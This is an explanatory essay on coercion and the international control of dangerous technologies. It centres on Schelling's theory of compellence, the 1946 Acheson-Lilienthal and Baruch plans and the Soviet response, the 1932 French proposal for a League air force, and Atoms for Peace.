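# Can coercion bring dangerous technologies under international control?

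## What coercion and international control mean

International control of a dangerous technology is any arrangement in which an authority beyond the state verifies, limits or owns it. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed such an authority for atomic energy. When the Soviet Union resisted, some people in the West asked whether threats could secure the agreement that negotiation had not. The same question has since arisen about Iran's nuclear programme and advanced artificial intelligence. In a 1947 speech quoted in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994), the philosopher Bertrand Russell said that the Soviet government would probably give way if the rest of the world insisted on international control "to the point of going to war". Russell was predicting only whether the Soviet government would give way. Whether a state continues to accept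 control after the threat has faded is a separate and harder question.

### Threats, force and offers

Coercion means getting another state to choose what you want by threatening harm or inflicting limited harm. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from brute force, which means taking or destroying the thing in dispute without needing the other side's consent. In his example, hunting down and exterminating the Comanches was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion. He distinguished the two by their purpose, since the killing might have looked much the same in either case.

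Schelling pointed out that brute force can accomplish only what requires no collaboration. This matters for arms control because an air force can wreck a nuclear plant against its owner's will, but it cannot make the owner's engineers declare a second plant, explain their records or let inspectors back in next year.

"Coercion" covers two kinds of threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep a state from starting something. The Western garrison in West Berlin was a deterrent, since it stayed in place and left any move to the Soviet side. Compellence, a word Schelling coined in the chapter *The Art of Commitment* to distinguish it from deterrence, is a threat meant to make a state do something or stop something it is already doing. The naval "quarantine" that President Kennedy placed around Cuba in October 1962 was compellent, since it was meant to make the Soviet government remove missiles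 that had already arrived. The ships could not remove the missiles themselves, but they made the Soviet government choose between a naval clash and a retreat.

Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent one needs a deadline, or the target can keep putting off compliance. It is also harder to specify what counts as cooperating than what counts as doing nothing. Complying with a compellent threat is harder to do without losing face, too. A state that never attacks can say it never meant to, but the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to withdraw its missiles from Cuba anyway. Demands for international control are nearly always compellent, because they require a state to take steps such as declaring its plants, admitting inspectors or shipping out material. Even "stop enriching uranium" is a compellent demand,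 because the target has to change course and somebody has to set a deadline.

An inducement is a promise of benefit in return for compliance, such as reactor fuel for a country that gives up making its own. In *The Art of Coercion*, a study of threats against nuclear programmes, Pauly (2025) objects to the common practice of counting the removal of sanctions as an inducement, since it is the end of a punishment. A government that disarms to escape sanctions is relying on the coercer's restraint, which may be less dependable than a delivery of fuel.

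A country starts a preventive war to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, when the rival is not about to attack. An American attack on the Soviet Union in 1947, before the Soviets had a bomb, would have been preventive. A country starts a pre-emptive war because it believes the enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute how close Egypt was to attacking. Perkins distinguishes urging preventive war outright from urging it *unless* the other side accepts international controls. In Schelling's terms, the first policy is brute force and the second is compellence with preventive war as the penalty, which calls for war only if the threat fails.

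### Four grades of control

The weakest form of international control is a government's unverified pledge to give up a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, has no inspectorate. Inspected renunciation is stronger because the state also lets outsiders look for signs of cheating.

If the weapons or plants already exist, control may mean dismantling them under supervision. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Supervision matters, as South Africa's case shows. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs on its own, and government documents that Pauly examined record a strategy, from 1989 to 1993, of concealing the past weapons work from inspectors.

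The strongest form of international control is international ownership, in which an international body holds the materials and plants. The United States proposed this in 1946. Under this arrangement, a government that wanted a bomb would have to seize a plant from its international managers, which is much more visible than misusing one of its own.

These grades of control require very different amounts of cooperation. A frightened government can sign a pledge quickly, but inspection and ownership require its officials to keep answering questions for decades, and Schelling's remark about collaboration applies throughout that time.

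### Nuclear materials and the inspection system

A nuclear weapon needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent. Uranium at 20 per cent or more counts as highly enriched, and weapon designers generally want about 90 per cent. Most of the work comes at the lower percentages. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90, which is why stocks well short of weapons grade cause alarm.

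Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238, the more common isotope of uranium, absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then separates it chemically from the spent fuel. Uranium enrichment and plutonium separation both have civilian uses, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so a ban on weapons achieves little unless someone also monitors the fuel industry.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the main example of inspected renunciation. It allows the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, to keep them, but commits these states to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection, and in exchange keep their right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may leave on three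 months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its safeguards are the accounting and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Governments declare what they hold, and inspectors count and sample it, put seals and cameras on it, and look for discrepancies. For planning, the agency assumes that a first bomb might be possible with 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. In 1997 its board approved an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work in states that choose to accept it. The IAEA owns none of the national plants it inspects and cannot punish anyone. Its board can report a state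 to the United Nations Security Council, and governments carry out any coercion that follows.

### When a state yields

In the usual account of coercion, as Pauly describes it, the coercer makes a threat and the target either concedes or defies it. If the target concedes, there is peace. If it defies the threat, the coercer either punishes it or backs down. Pauly adds that the coercer also has a choice after the target concedes, and may punish it anyway. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), likewise have the target ask whether the challenger will carry out the threat if it resists, and whether the challenger will refrain from further demands if it complies.

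A simple inequality expresses the choice. A state yields if

Y + rX < pW

The left side is the expected loss from yielding. Y is what the state loses by complying (the weapon, the money already spent, the loss of face), r is the chance that it is attacked anyway, and X is the harm from that attack. The right side is the expected loss from refusing, where p is the chance that the coercer carries out the threat and W is the state's loss if it does. Both p and r are the target's own estimates, so the coercer's private intentions affect the decision only to the extent that the target can discern them.

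Suppose the target would lose 30 by complying and 100 in the threatened war, and it puts the chance of war at one half if it refuses. If it trusts the coercer completely, it expects to lose 30 by yielding and 50 by refusing, so it yields. Now suppose it sees a chance r = 0.3 of being attacked after it has disarmed, with a further loss of 100. Its expected loss from yielding rises to 60, so it refuses, although the threat is as believable as before. In this example, the target refuses whenever r is above 0.2.

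| Illustrative case | Y | r | X | p | W | Cost of yielding | Cost of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, promise fully trusted | 30 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 50 | Yields |
| Same threat, promise doubted | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 50 | Refuses |
| Stronger threat, same doubt | 30 | 0.3 | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 60 | 70 | Yields |
| Stronger threat, deeper doubt | 30 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.7 | 100 | 80 | 70 | Refuses |

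The two lower rows show why the effect of building up more force is uncertain. Cebul and colleagues argue that greater power makes a state's threats more credible but makes its assurances, or promises not to punish a state that complies, less credible. They argue that theory alone cannot settle which effect will be larger. Assurances are hardest to make credible when there is a commitment problem, meaning that one side will later have both the power and the motive to break the bargain.

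Pressure can also raise Y. Schelling recalled a saying of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, about Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that the Chinese Nationalists held with American backing. Dulles said the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not let itself be forced to evacuate it. By the same logic, Schelling thought, American bombing could make North Vietnam more eager to reduce its support for the insurgents in the South but also make it more damaging to be seen doing so. An inducement lowers Y, because any benefit the coercer offers is subtracted from it.

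This account treats a government as one calculating person, which it is not. Schelling observed that coercing a government may require a shift in who holds authority within it, and he read Japan's surrender in 1945 partly in that way. Still, the inequality helps explain why American threats often fail. Pauly reports that they have historically succeeded 18, 29 or 31 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. These figures probably understate what threats achieve, because governments tend to issue them in hard cases and nobody can count the programmes that fear kept from starting. Even so, if only p and W mattered, the strongest state in the world should succeed more often.

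### Complying once and complying for good

The Cuban crisis suited compellence unusually well. As Schelling noted, Washington knew what it wanted, the Soviets were able to do it, and it was reasonably clear how quickly they could act and how others might check that they had. The Soviets could also finish removing the missiles, whereas a state under a control regime must keep refraining from building the weapon and keep proving that it has not built it.

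Threats work poorly for that kind of demand. In Schelling's example, a coercer cannot conduct a six-week bombing campaign and stop it when the enemy has been quiet for six months. He argued that when compliance takes time, the coercer needs a pledge, a guarantee, a hostage, or a threat it can resume. Between the world wars, British airmen who bombed the villages of rebellious Arab tribes demanded hostages, apparently in part so they could enforce the terms later without bombing again.

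The inequality gives the same result when applied year by year. Let Y be the yearly loss from staying under control, keep Y at 30 and W at 100, and suppose the target trusts the coercer completely. The state then stays in the regime only while it believes the chance of punishment for leaving is above 0.3. If the coercer elects a new government or its allies tire of sanctions, and that estimate falls to 0.2, the state does better by leaving, despite its original surrender.

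A regime can therefore outlast the pressure that created it in two ways. The original coercer, or a standing body that takes over the job, may keep a credible penalty in place. Or Y may fall until the state would rather stay than leave, for example because the faction that wanted the weapon has lost office, a feared neighbour has accepted the same limits, or the economy has come to depend on trade that the weapon would end. The regime has stopped resting on coercion only in the second case.

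### Four kinds of target

How much of this a coercer can achieve depends heavily on its target. A defeated state is the easiest to push into signing. Schelling described surrender negotiations as often so one-sided that the victor doesn't need to carry out its threat of violence, as with France after its army collapsed in 1940. The victor can also occupy the country and search it by force, so it relies much less on the country's collaboration while its troops stay.

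An ally fears losing support more than being bombed. In June 1945 French troops held the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against their allies' wishes and said they would treat any attempt to remove them as hostile. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the army withdrew. Here W was the loss of American supplies, and r was close to zero because the French had little reason to expect an American attack once they had complied.

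A strong state can credibly threaten a weak one with force, but the weak state also has reason to fear that complying won't make it safe. Pauly counts at least twenty-one occasions when states have threatened sanctions or force to uphold the ban on the spread of nuclear weapons, and studies four closely: South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran. He concludes that the United States has trouble coercing weak countries "because of its strength, not in spite of it".

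A peer rival can hit back. Schelling wrote that military strengths may cancel each other but the capacity to hurt does not, so two equal powers can each do the other terrible damage even if neither can disarm the other. The rival's capacity to hurt makes the coercer less willing to act, which lowers p. Russell was speaking in the short interval when the Soviet Union had a great power's army but not yet the bomb.

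## The Baruch Plan and the proposal for international ownership

The agreement that Russell wanted to press on the Soviet Union began with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr. In May 1944, more than a year before the first atomic test, Bohr urged Winston Churchill to tell the Soviet government about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. He urged President Roosevelt to do the same in August. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of atomic policy in the 1940s, point out that Bohr asked for a full exchange of information and some "guarantee of common security" without working out how anyone would verify an agreement or dispose of the weapons. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but the meeting mainly led Roosevelt to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

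In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the war, gave Secretary of State James Byrnes a plan for international control in stages. A United Nations agency would first circulate basic science and give scientists free access to one another's research. United Nations inspectors would then start work while governments gradually exchanged information on raw materials and plants, and finally the most secret know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes had taken a harder line earlier that year, but he adopted a modified version of Bush's plan in December, once he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. He left key passages on stages out of the proposal he presented at a conference in Moscow that month, and had to restore them after Truman objected. At the conference Stalin agreed to a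 United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. The order of the steps remained in dispute throughout the negotiations.

### Why inspection alone would fail

To prepare an American position for the new commission, Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the leading physicist of the wartime bomb project, was their main scientific voice, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. In March 1946 they finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It describes how the consultants began by trying to design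 an inspection system and unanimously abandoned the attempt.

The consultants proposed international ownership mainly because civilian and military work overlap. If governments promise not to make weapons but keep their own plants, inspectors have to work out what the owners intend to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant (a factory that enriches uranium as a gas), and these inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also have to track where scientists worked, and probably students too.

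The inspectors would have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. But the consultants doubted that such capable people would take a job auditing others and looking for bad faith. They also expected political trouble, because inspectors would be questioning a government's honesty every day among its own citizens, whereas diplomats can do so in private. Each government's suspicion of its neighbours would also give it a reason to start a secret programme.

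The International Atomic Energy Agency later relied on inspecting nationally owned plants, the method the consultants had rejected. This doesn't refute the consultants, because the problem they were trying to solve was rivalry between the great powers, which never submitted their own weapons programmes to inspection.

### What the authority would own

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can turn into bomb material if there is some uranium to start with. The authority would run the mines and refineries, hold the stockpiles, and build and operate the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also carry out all research on atomic explosives, so that no government could surprise it with a new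 kind of weapon. Governments and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, run small research reactors, and operate power reactors on fuel leased from the authority. The consultants estimated that this international monopoly would cover about half of all atomic power.

International ownership changes what an inspector has to prove. An inspector of legal national mines must show that somebody is diverting the ore, but if only the international authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. The consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The same applied to a plutonium reactor outside the authority's control, or to a government's interference with an international plant. The authority would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions, but it would still have to look for hidden mines, and it would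 need a right to survey any region again as knowledge improved.

A technical assumption behind this scheme turned out to be weak. The consultants thought power reactors would be safe in national hands because the authority could "denature" their fuel by adding another isotope, so that it would not readily explode. They admitted that a determined country could remove the additive, and guessed that it would then need two or three years to make a few bombs. Other scientists doubted the idea at once. According to a Department of State press notice of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had already called together a group of its scientists to examine denaturing. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that later experience has not supported the idea. Without denaturing, the authority would have had to operate the power stations too, or go back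 to inspecting national ones.

The consultants also counted on good uranium being rare. By the 1950s, prospectors had found far more of it than anyone expected, which made control of the mines unworkable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from the Los Alamos laboratory (Summerscales, 2026). So even if every government had signed in 1946, the authority would soon have had to search for hidden mines on a much larger scale than its designers had planned.

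One of the consultants' criteria for any plan was that, if it failed, a country such as the United States should still be relatively secure compared with others. They therefore wanted the authority to distribute its plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If the authority broke up and every government seized the plants on its own soil, comparable shares would prevent any great power from starting with a large lead, whereas putting all the plants in America would leave the others helpless. A government thinking of seizing its plants would also have to expect its rivals to do the same.

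Spreading the plants among several countries might have helped control outlast the pressure used to establish it, because the deterrent to leaving would not have depended on one coercer's continued willingness to fight. But the United States would have given up its monopoly for a world in which several countries, presumably including the Soviet Union, had plants within reach that could make bombs. The authority also could not have equalised experience, because American engineers already knew how to build bombs. The consultants acknowledged that allotting mines, stockpiles and plants among countries would raise extremely difficult questions of policy. They did not name the countries or say what would happen to the existing bombs.

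### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

In March 1946 President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch declined to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He kept the authority to change it, and on 14 June he presented a plan that was much harder on violators than the report had been.

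The consultants had deliberately avoided discussing punishment because they did not want to propose terms that implied mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, part of a US Department of Energy history. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. He also wanted to remove the veto, the right of each of the five permanent members of the Security Council to block its decisions. The Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that he thought a simple majority should decide on penalties, so that no great power could shield itself.

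Baruch also decided that the first step would be a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, with no American disclosure in return at that stage. The United States would disarm last, an order Baruch inherited from the consultants, who had also left the handover of bombs to the end. Acheson's committee had stressed that its plan did not oblige America to stop making bombs when the authority opened. Historians disagree about Baruch's plan for mining. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he left it to private industry, with the authority only licensing and inspecting, while Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, describes an authority that would still own the mines.

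Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the sequence. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) identifies three issues that divided the two sides: the form of control, the stages of transition, and enforcement, including the veto. The two plans' clauses compare as follows.

| Matter | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
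| Ownership | The authority owns mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors | The authority owns or manages whatever threatens world security and licenses the rest | No international ownership |
| Opening step | Governments share information in stages; the authority takes over raw materials first | The authority surveys raw materials | Governments ban the making and use of atomic weapons |
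| American bombs | Handover comes last; the date for ending production stays open | Disarmament follows once control is working | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Checking | The authority learns most from running the industry and also inspects | The authority inspects | A committee under the Security Council oversees compliance |
| Punishment | No provision | Swift penalties, possibly atomic attack | Each state punishes this "crime against humanity" under its own law |
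| Veto | No provision | No veto over punishment | Veto applies to all atomic matters |

Gromyko's terms required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could tell whether the Soviet Union was building its own. His penalty clause was also flawed, because a government that secretly ordered a bomb would be responsible for prosecuting itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe the Soviet government proposed the plan as propaganda, without expecting anyone to accept it, and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme.

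Baruch spent much of the summer on the veto, and several Americans thought he was wasting his time. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway and no voting rule would matter. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, added that after a serious violation the other signatories would be free to act as they saw fit, even to declare war. These arguments are persuasive about punishment but less so about the routine operation of a control system. Gromyko wanted the veto to cover every atomic question, and a government with that power could have used it to block inspections or findings it disliked.

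### The vote of December 1946

Soviet diplomats knew they had a weak case on verification. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses papers from Stalin's files to show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, settled the details of the Soviet position by cable. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose the whole idea of control. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control was necessary". The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan before the General Assembly as a way to keep the American monopoly, and said that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else".

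In November Molotov asked permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved within two days. This was a concession on paper, since the June plan had not mentioned inspectors. But Molotov placed them within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Holloway doubts that either man thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted to keep the Americans from gaining politically from their monopoly, and he could criticise Baruch more effectively with a coherent alternative.

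At the end of December the commission voted on a report that contained Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The majority was little evidence of whether the plan could have worked, because the Soviet Union was the one country whose consent was indispensable. The report passed, but the abstentions foreshadowed the plan's failure in the Security Council, which never adopted it. In March 1947 the council asked the commission for a second report. In its third, in May 1948, the commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

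### The transparency-security trade-off

The Baruch Plan also faced a problem more basic than its disputed clauses, the transparency-security trade-off, which better drafting could not have removed. Each party to an arms agreement has to see enough of the other's activity to be sure that the other isn't cheating, but whatever it sees may also help it attack. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the general problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), on which Zaidi and Dafoe draw.

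A simple scale makes the problem clear. Let inspection run from 0 (none) to 100 (complete access). Let A be the least inspection that would reassure the inspecting side, and S the most that the inspected side can allow without exposing itself to attack. An agreement is possible only if

A ≤ S

If A is 70 and S is 40, no level of inspection suits both sides, even if both sincerely want a treaty. To reach one, they would have to lower A or raise S. A sensor that detects cheating from a distance, without revealing where the vulnerable plants are, would lower A. Forces that could survive an attack and strike back would raise S.

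In 1946 the United States wanted more access to Soviet territory than the Soviet Union could safely allow. American officials knew very little about the Soviet programme, so they needed extensive inspection before they would feel safe giving up their bombs. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapon with which to retaliate and relied on secrecy for protection. Inspectors who located its mines and plants would also have identified targets for an attack. This fear was reasonable, because in the late 1940s American planners lacked intelligence and had immense difficulty choosing targets for air attack in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also worried that foreigners moving freely about the country might weaken the regime.

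International ownership would have lowered A, since a forbidden mine is easier to recognise than a misused one. But it would not have raised S, because the authority's geologists would still have had to survey the country and its staff would have worked inside the most sensitive plants.

The trade-off also explains why the two governments fought so hard over stages. In July 1946 Wallace put the Soviet side to Truman. He argued that the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases covering half the globe. Wallace said Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards immediately, and telling them that "after we have seen her cards we will decide whether we want to continue". Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since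 the United States could abandon the process partway through, having given up very little.

The objection can be put as a gamble. Let q be the Soviet estimate of the chance that the United States would carry on to the last stage. Let G be the gain to the Soviet Union from completed disarmament, and L its loss if it revealed its plants and the Americans then stopped. Beginning the process makes sense only if

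qG > (1 − q)L

If G is 50 and L is 100, q has to be above two-thirds. Few people in Moscow could have thought it was that high by the summer of 1946. Under Gromyko's order of steps, the Americans would have faced the same gamble, because they would have destroyed their bombs before learning whether the Soviet Union would submit to serious inspection.

Wallace did understate what the Americans would be giving away. Acheson's committee had estimated that the information needed merely to discuss the consultants' plan could save a well-equipped country up to a year in a five-year bomb programme. In 1946 Soviet engineers were struggling with their first experimental reactor, and even the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of the Manhattan Project that the American government had published in August 1945, was useful to them. Both sides therefore had something to lose by going first, and the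 losses would be hard to reverse because inspectors would still know where the plants were and engineers would still know how they worked.

### Why the negotiations failed

The simplest explanation for Stalin's refusal is that he intended to build his own bomb. He had launched a crash programme to do so in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed foreign missions on Soviet soil. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making a Soviet bomb. This is strong first-hand testimony, though it came late and from an interested party. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If he was right, Stalin refused partly because of what he expected the Americans to do.

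Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his associates thought their plan was the best America could offer and preferred no agreement to a weaker one. That preference was defensible. The American military had shrunk after the war and regarded the bomb as necessary to deter a Soviet invasion of western Europe. Groves was saying that the Soviets would need about twenty years to build a bomb, so going without a treaty seemed to carry little risk. News of Soviet atomic spying in February 1946 hardened opinion, and by the middle of the year Truman had lost interest in concessions. Summerscales quotes Oppenheimer, who later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Oppenheimer considered Soviet non-cooperation an essential part of why no agreement was reached, but he also faulted his own government for not taking the matter directly to the Soviet leaders.

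Better staging is unlikely to have rescued the talks. The United States might have stopped making bombs on the day the survey began, or matched each Soviet disclosure with one of its own. This would have answered Wallace and undercut *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, which asked why America should go on producing bombs throughout the transition. But Stalin was committed to building a bomb whatever the order of the steps, and a fairer sequence would have reduced Baruch's support among the Americans who accepted his plan because it risked so little.

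Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. Without the muddle in Washington or Baruch's vanity, the conflict of interests and the trade-off would still have remained. They think only very different circumstances might have led to control, such as Stalin's death in 1945, much less conflict over Europe and Asia, or rough military equality between the two powers, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. They also list a successful American attack or other coercion that halted the Soviet programme.

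I find no good reason in the record to dispute this conclusion as far as 1946 goes.

However, this conclusion rests on a single case and on Soviet archives that historians have explored much less fully than American ones. It leaves open whether international ownership could work between states that trusted each other more or had less to hide.

### Was the plan itself coercive?

The Baruch Plan proposed punishments only for members who broke its rules. In Schelling's terms, these were deterrent threats, and they would have applied to the Soviet Union only after it had agreed to them. A compellent threat needs a deadline and a penalty for refusal, and Baruch set neither for joining the plan.

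The American monopoly still affected the bargaining. Baruch came to believe that America could get what it wanted by insisting, because, as Williams quotes him, "we've got it and they haven't". If the talks failed, the United States would remain the only atomic power, and Baruch and his associates expected its dominance to last for decades. He could therefore demand a great deal without threatening anybody.

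The Soviet government saw the proposed regime itself as a threat. The United States and its allies dominated the United Nations, and Skobel'tsyn thought that any controlling body would probably be American in practice. If the Soviet Union joined, it would reveal its plants and then live under rules that let a majority friendly to Washington authorise an attack on it. It faced no announced penalty for staying out. In the inequality from the previous section, Y was large because compliance meant giving up the bomb programme and opening the country. The survey increased r, the chance of attack after complying, and p, the chance of punishment for refusing, was low, so refusal was the better choice for the Soviet Union.

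Byrnes had already found the bomb disappointing as a bargaining tool in 1945. Wu similarly argues that, throughout the period to 1949, it was too powerful to use to influence how countries aligned themselves. Hiroshima had led the Soviet government to speed up its own programme, and the American monopoly, with no stated threat behind it, gave that government little reason to stop. Baruch had not threatened war if the Soviet government rejected the plan, but others soon called for an ultimatum that would.

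## Other offers to share or pool strategic technologies

Governments have also tried to win control of a dangerous technology by offering something in return. They can share knowledge, equipment or material with another country, or several countries can pool what they own under common management. Either offer lowers Y, the target's loss from complying, and gives the target no new reason to fear attack. But most offers that succeeded required much less control than the American plan of 1946.

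### Aircraft for the League of Nations

In February 1932 France proposed that governments hand their heavy bombers to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Many people then expected the next war to open with a "knock-out blow", in which bombers would destroy cities and force a surrender within days or weeks. The British politician Stanley Baldwin warned Parliament that year that "the bomber will always get through". He also spoke favourably, if without much hope, of putting civil aviation under international control (Holman, 2009, *World police for world peace*).

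Airliners mattered because they could carry bombs. If every government scrapped its air force, the country with the largest airline would have the strongest makeshift bomber fleet. The consultants of 1946 faced the same problem with reactors and proposed international ownership, which resembled the French proposal.

The League of Nations' *Proposals of the French Delegation* (1932) called for governments to transfer bombers above a certain weight to a League air force. Only an international service could fly large airliners, which the League could requisition at any time. A government could keep medium bombers if it promised them to the League for use against aggressors and let the League inspect them permanently. The French left the weight limits as letters (x, y and z) for experts to fill in. A country that suffered an illegal air attack could immediately use all its aircraft, including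 those promised to the League.

In return, France wanted compulsory arbitration of disputes, an agreed definition of an aggressor, rapid decisions by whoever commanded the force, and international supervision of all arms agreements. Nothing would take effect until every signatory had ratified. In April the French delegation added detail in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932). International unions would own the large civil aircraft and divide new orders among the members' factories, while airfields would stay in national hands. The delegation insisted that none of this affected the essential sovereign rights of states.

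Few other governments agreed. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* reported an Italian joke that André Tardieu, the French war minister, had looked at 57 armed states and proposed a 58th. Lord Cecil, a British founder of the League, thought the French should first say what disarmament they would accept. There was reason to be suspicious of the plan, because one of its designers, Louis Aubert, wrote in a private note that its central idea of common action against aggressors was "unreal" and was real only "as a tactic" (quoted in Davies 2004, *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34*).

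France did reduce its demands. In November 1932 a new French government asked Britain and the United States only to consult when someone threatened the peace, which both were already willing to do. By September 1933, Davies reports, France was prepared to destroy its heavy weapons after a four-year trial of inspection. But Hitler had come to power in January, and Germany left the conference in October. The concessions might have mattered more if France had made them earlier.

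The British and Americans had their own objections. Britain wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police" purposes, as it was doing in Iraq. In February 1933 the British minister Anthony Eden argued for control of civil aviation, but according to a press report, *Control of Aviation*, the American delegate replied that it was neither feasible nor desirable for the United States. Two years later the plan was still before the conference's air committee. Hansard (1935) records that Eden told Parliament that pressing for new talks would serve no useful purpose until governments had reached a wider understanding.

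J. M. Spaight, a jurist at the British Air Ministry, had argued that no nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace, so a European federation would have to come before an international air force. The French proposal reversed this order and also depended on potential aggressors joining. In 1934 the British internationalist Philip Noel Baker thought a thousand aircraft would be enough to police a Europe without national air forces. By 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would stay out, and L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore, wanted about 3,000. According to Holman, Noel Baker planned to base his force in small countries such as Sweden so that no great power could seize the aircraft, and did not rely on a "strategic balance" like the one proposed in 1946.

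The idea survived the Second World War in reduced form. Planners wrote an international air force into the 1944 blueprint for the United Nations, and Article 45 of the UN Charter asks members to keep national air contingents ready for common action. No such force has ever existed, as Zaidi notes in *Technological Internationalism and World Order* (2021). Also in 1944, New Zealand, with Australia's support, proposed a single world airline that all countries would own and staff, according to ATAG's *A global airline and the visionary spirit behind the Chicago Convention*. The conference that considered the proposal led instead to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards and owns no airlines. Commercial interests counted here as much as fear of war. Zaidi shows that British planners hoped a strong international regime would hold back American airlines, while most American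 internationalists, like their government and industry, preferred light regulation.

### From a uranium bank to an inspectorate

President Eisenhower made a smaller offer on atomic energy. In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, later known as "Atoms for Peace", he proposed that the atomic powers each give uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would store it and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. Governments could begin with small deposits without first agreeing on inspections of each other's weapons plants, the issue over which the talks of the 1940s had failed.

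The offer also served American interests. Eisenhower noted in his diary that the United States could contribute two or three times as much as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position. The Soviet government objected that the plan would leave both countries free to keep making bombs. In 1954 Molotov warned Dulles that power reactors would spread material that other countries could use to make bombs. The Soviet Union nevertheless joined the negotiations, and the new agency, the IAEA, began work in 1957.

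The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but hardly any governments asked for the material, and the bank never really operated. Washington had already begun to supply reactors and fuel through direct agreements with other countries. A government that wanted a research reactor could get one faster that way, and the supplier kept the political credit and the commercial contracts.

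The IAEA did keep its authority to inspect. The American agreements required the buyer to promise not to make weapons with what it received, and usually to admit American inspectors. In the 1960s the United States began to hand these inspections over to the IAEA, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty later widened them. In the 1950s, therefore, each country was asked only to accept inspection of particular imports in exchange for receiving them.

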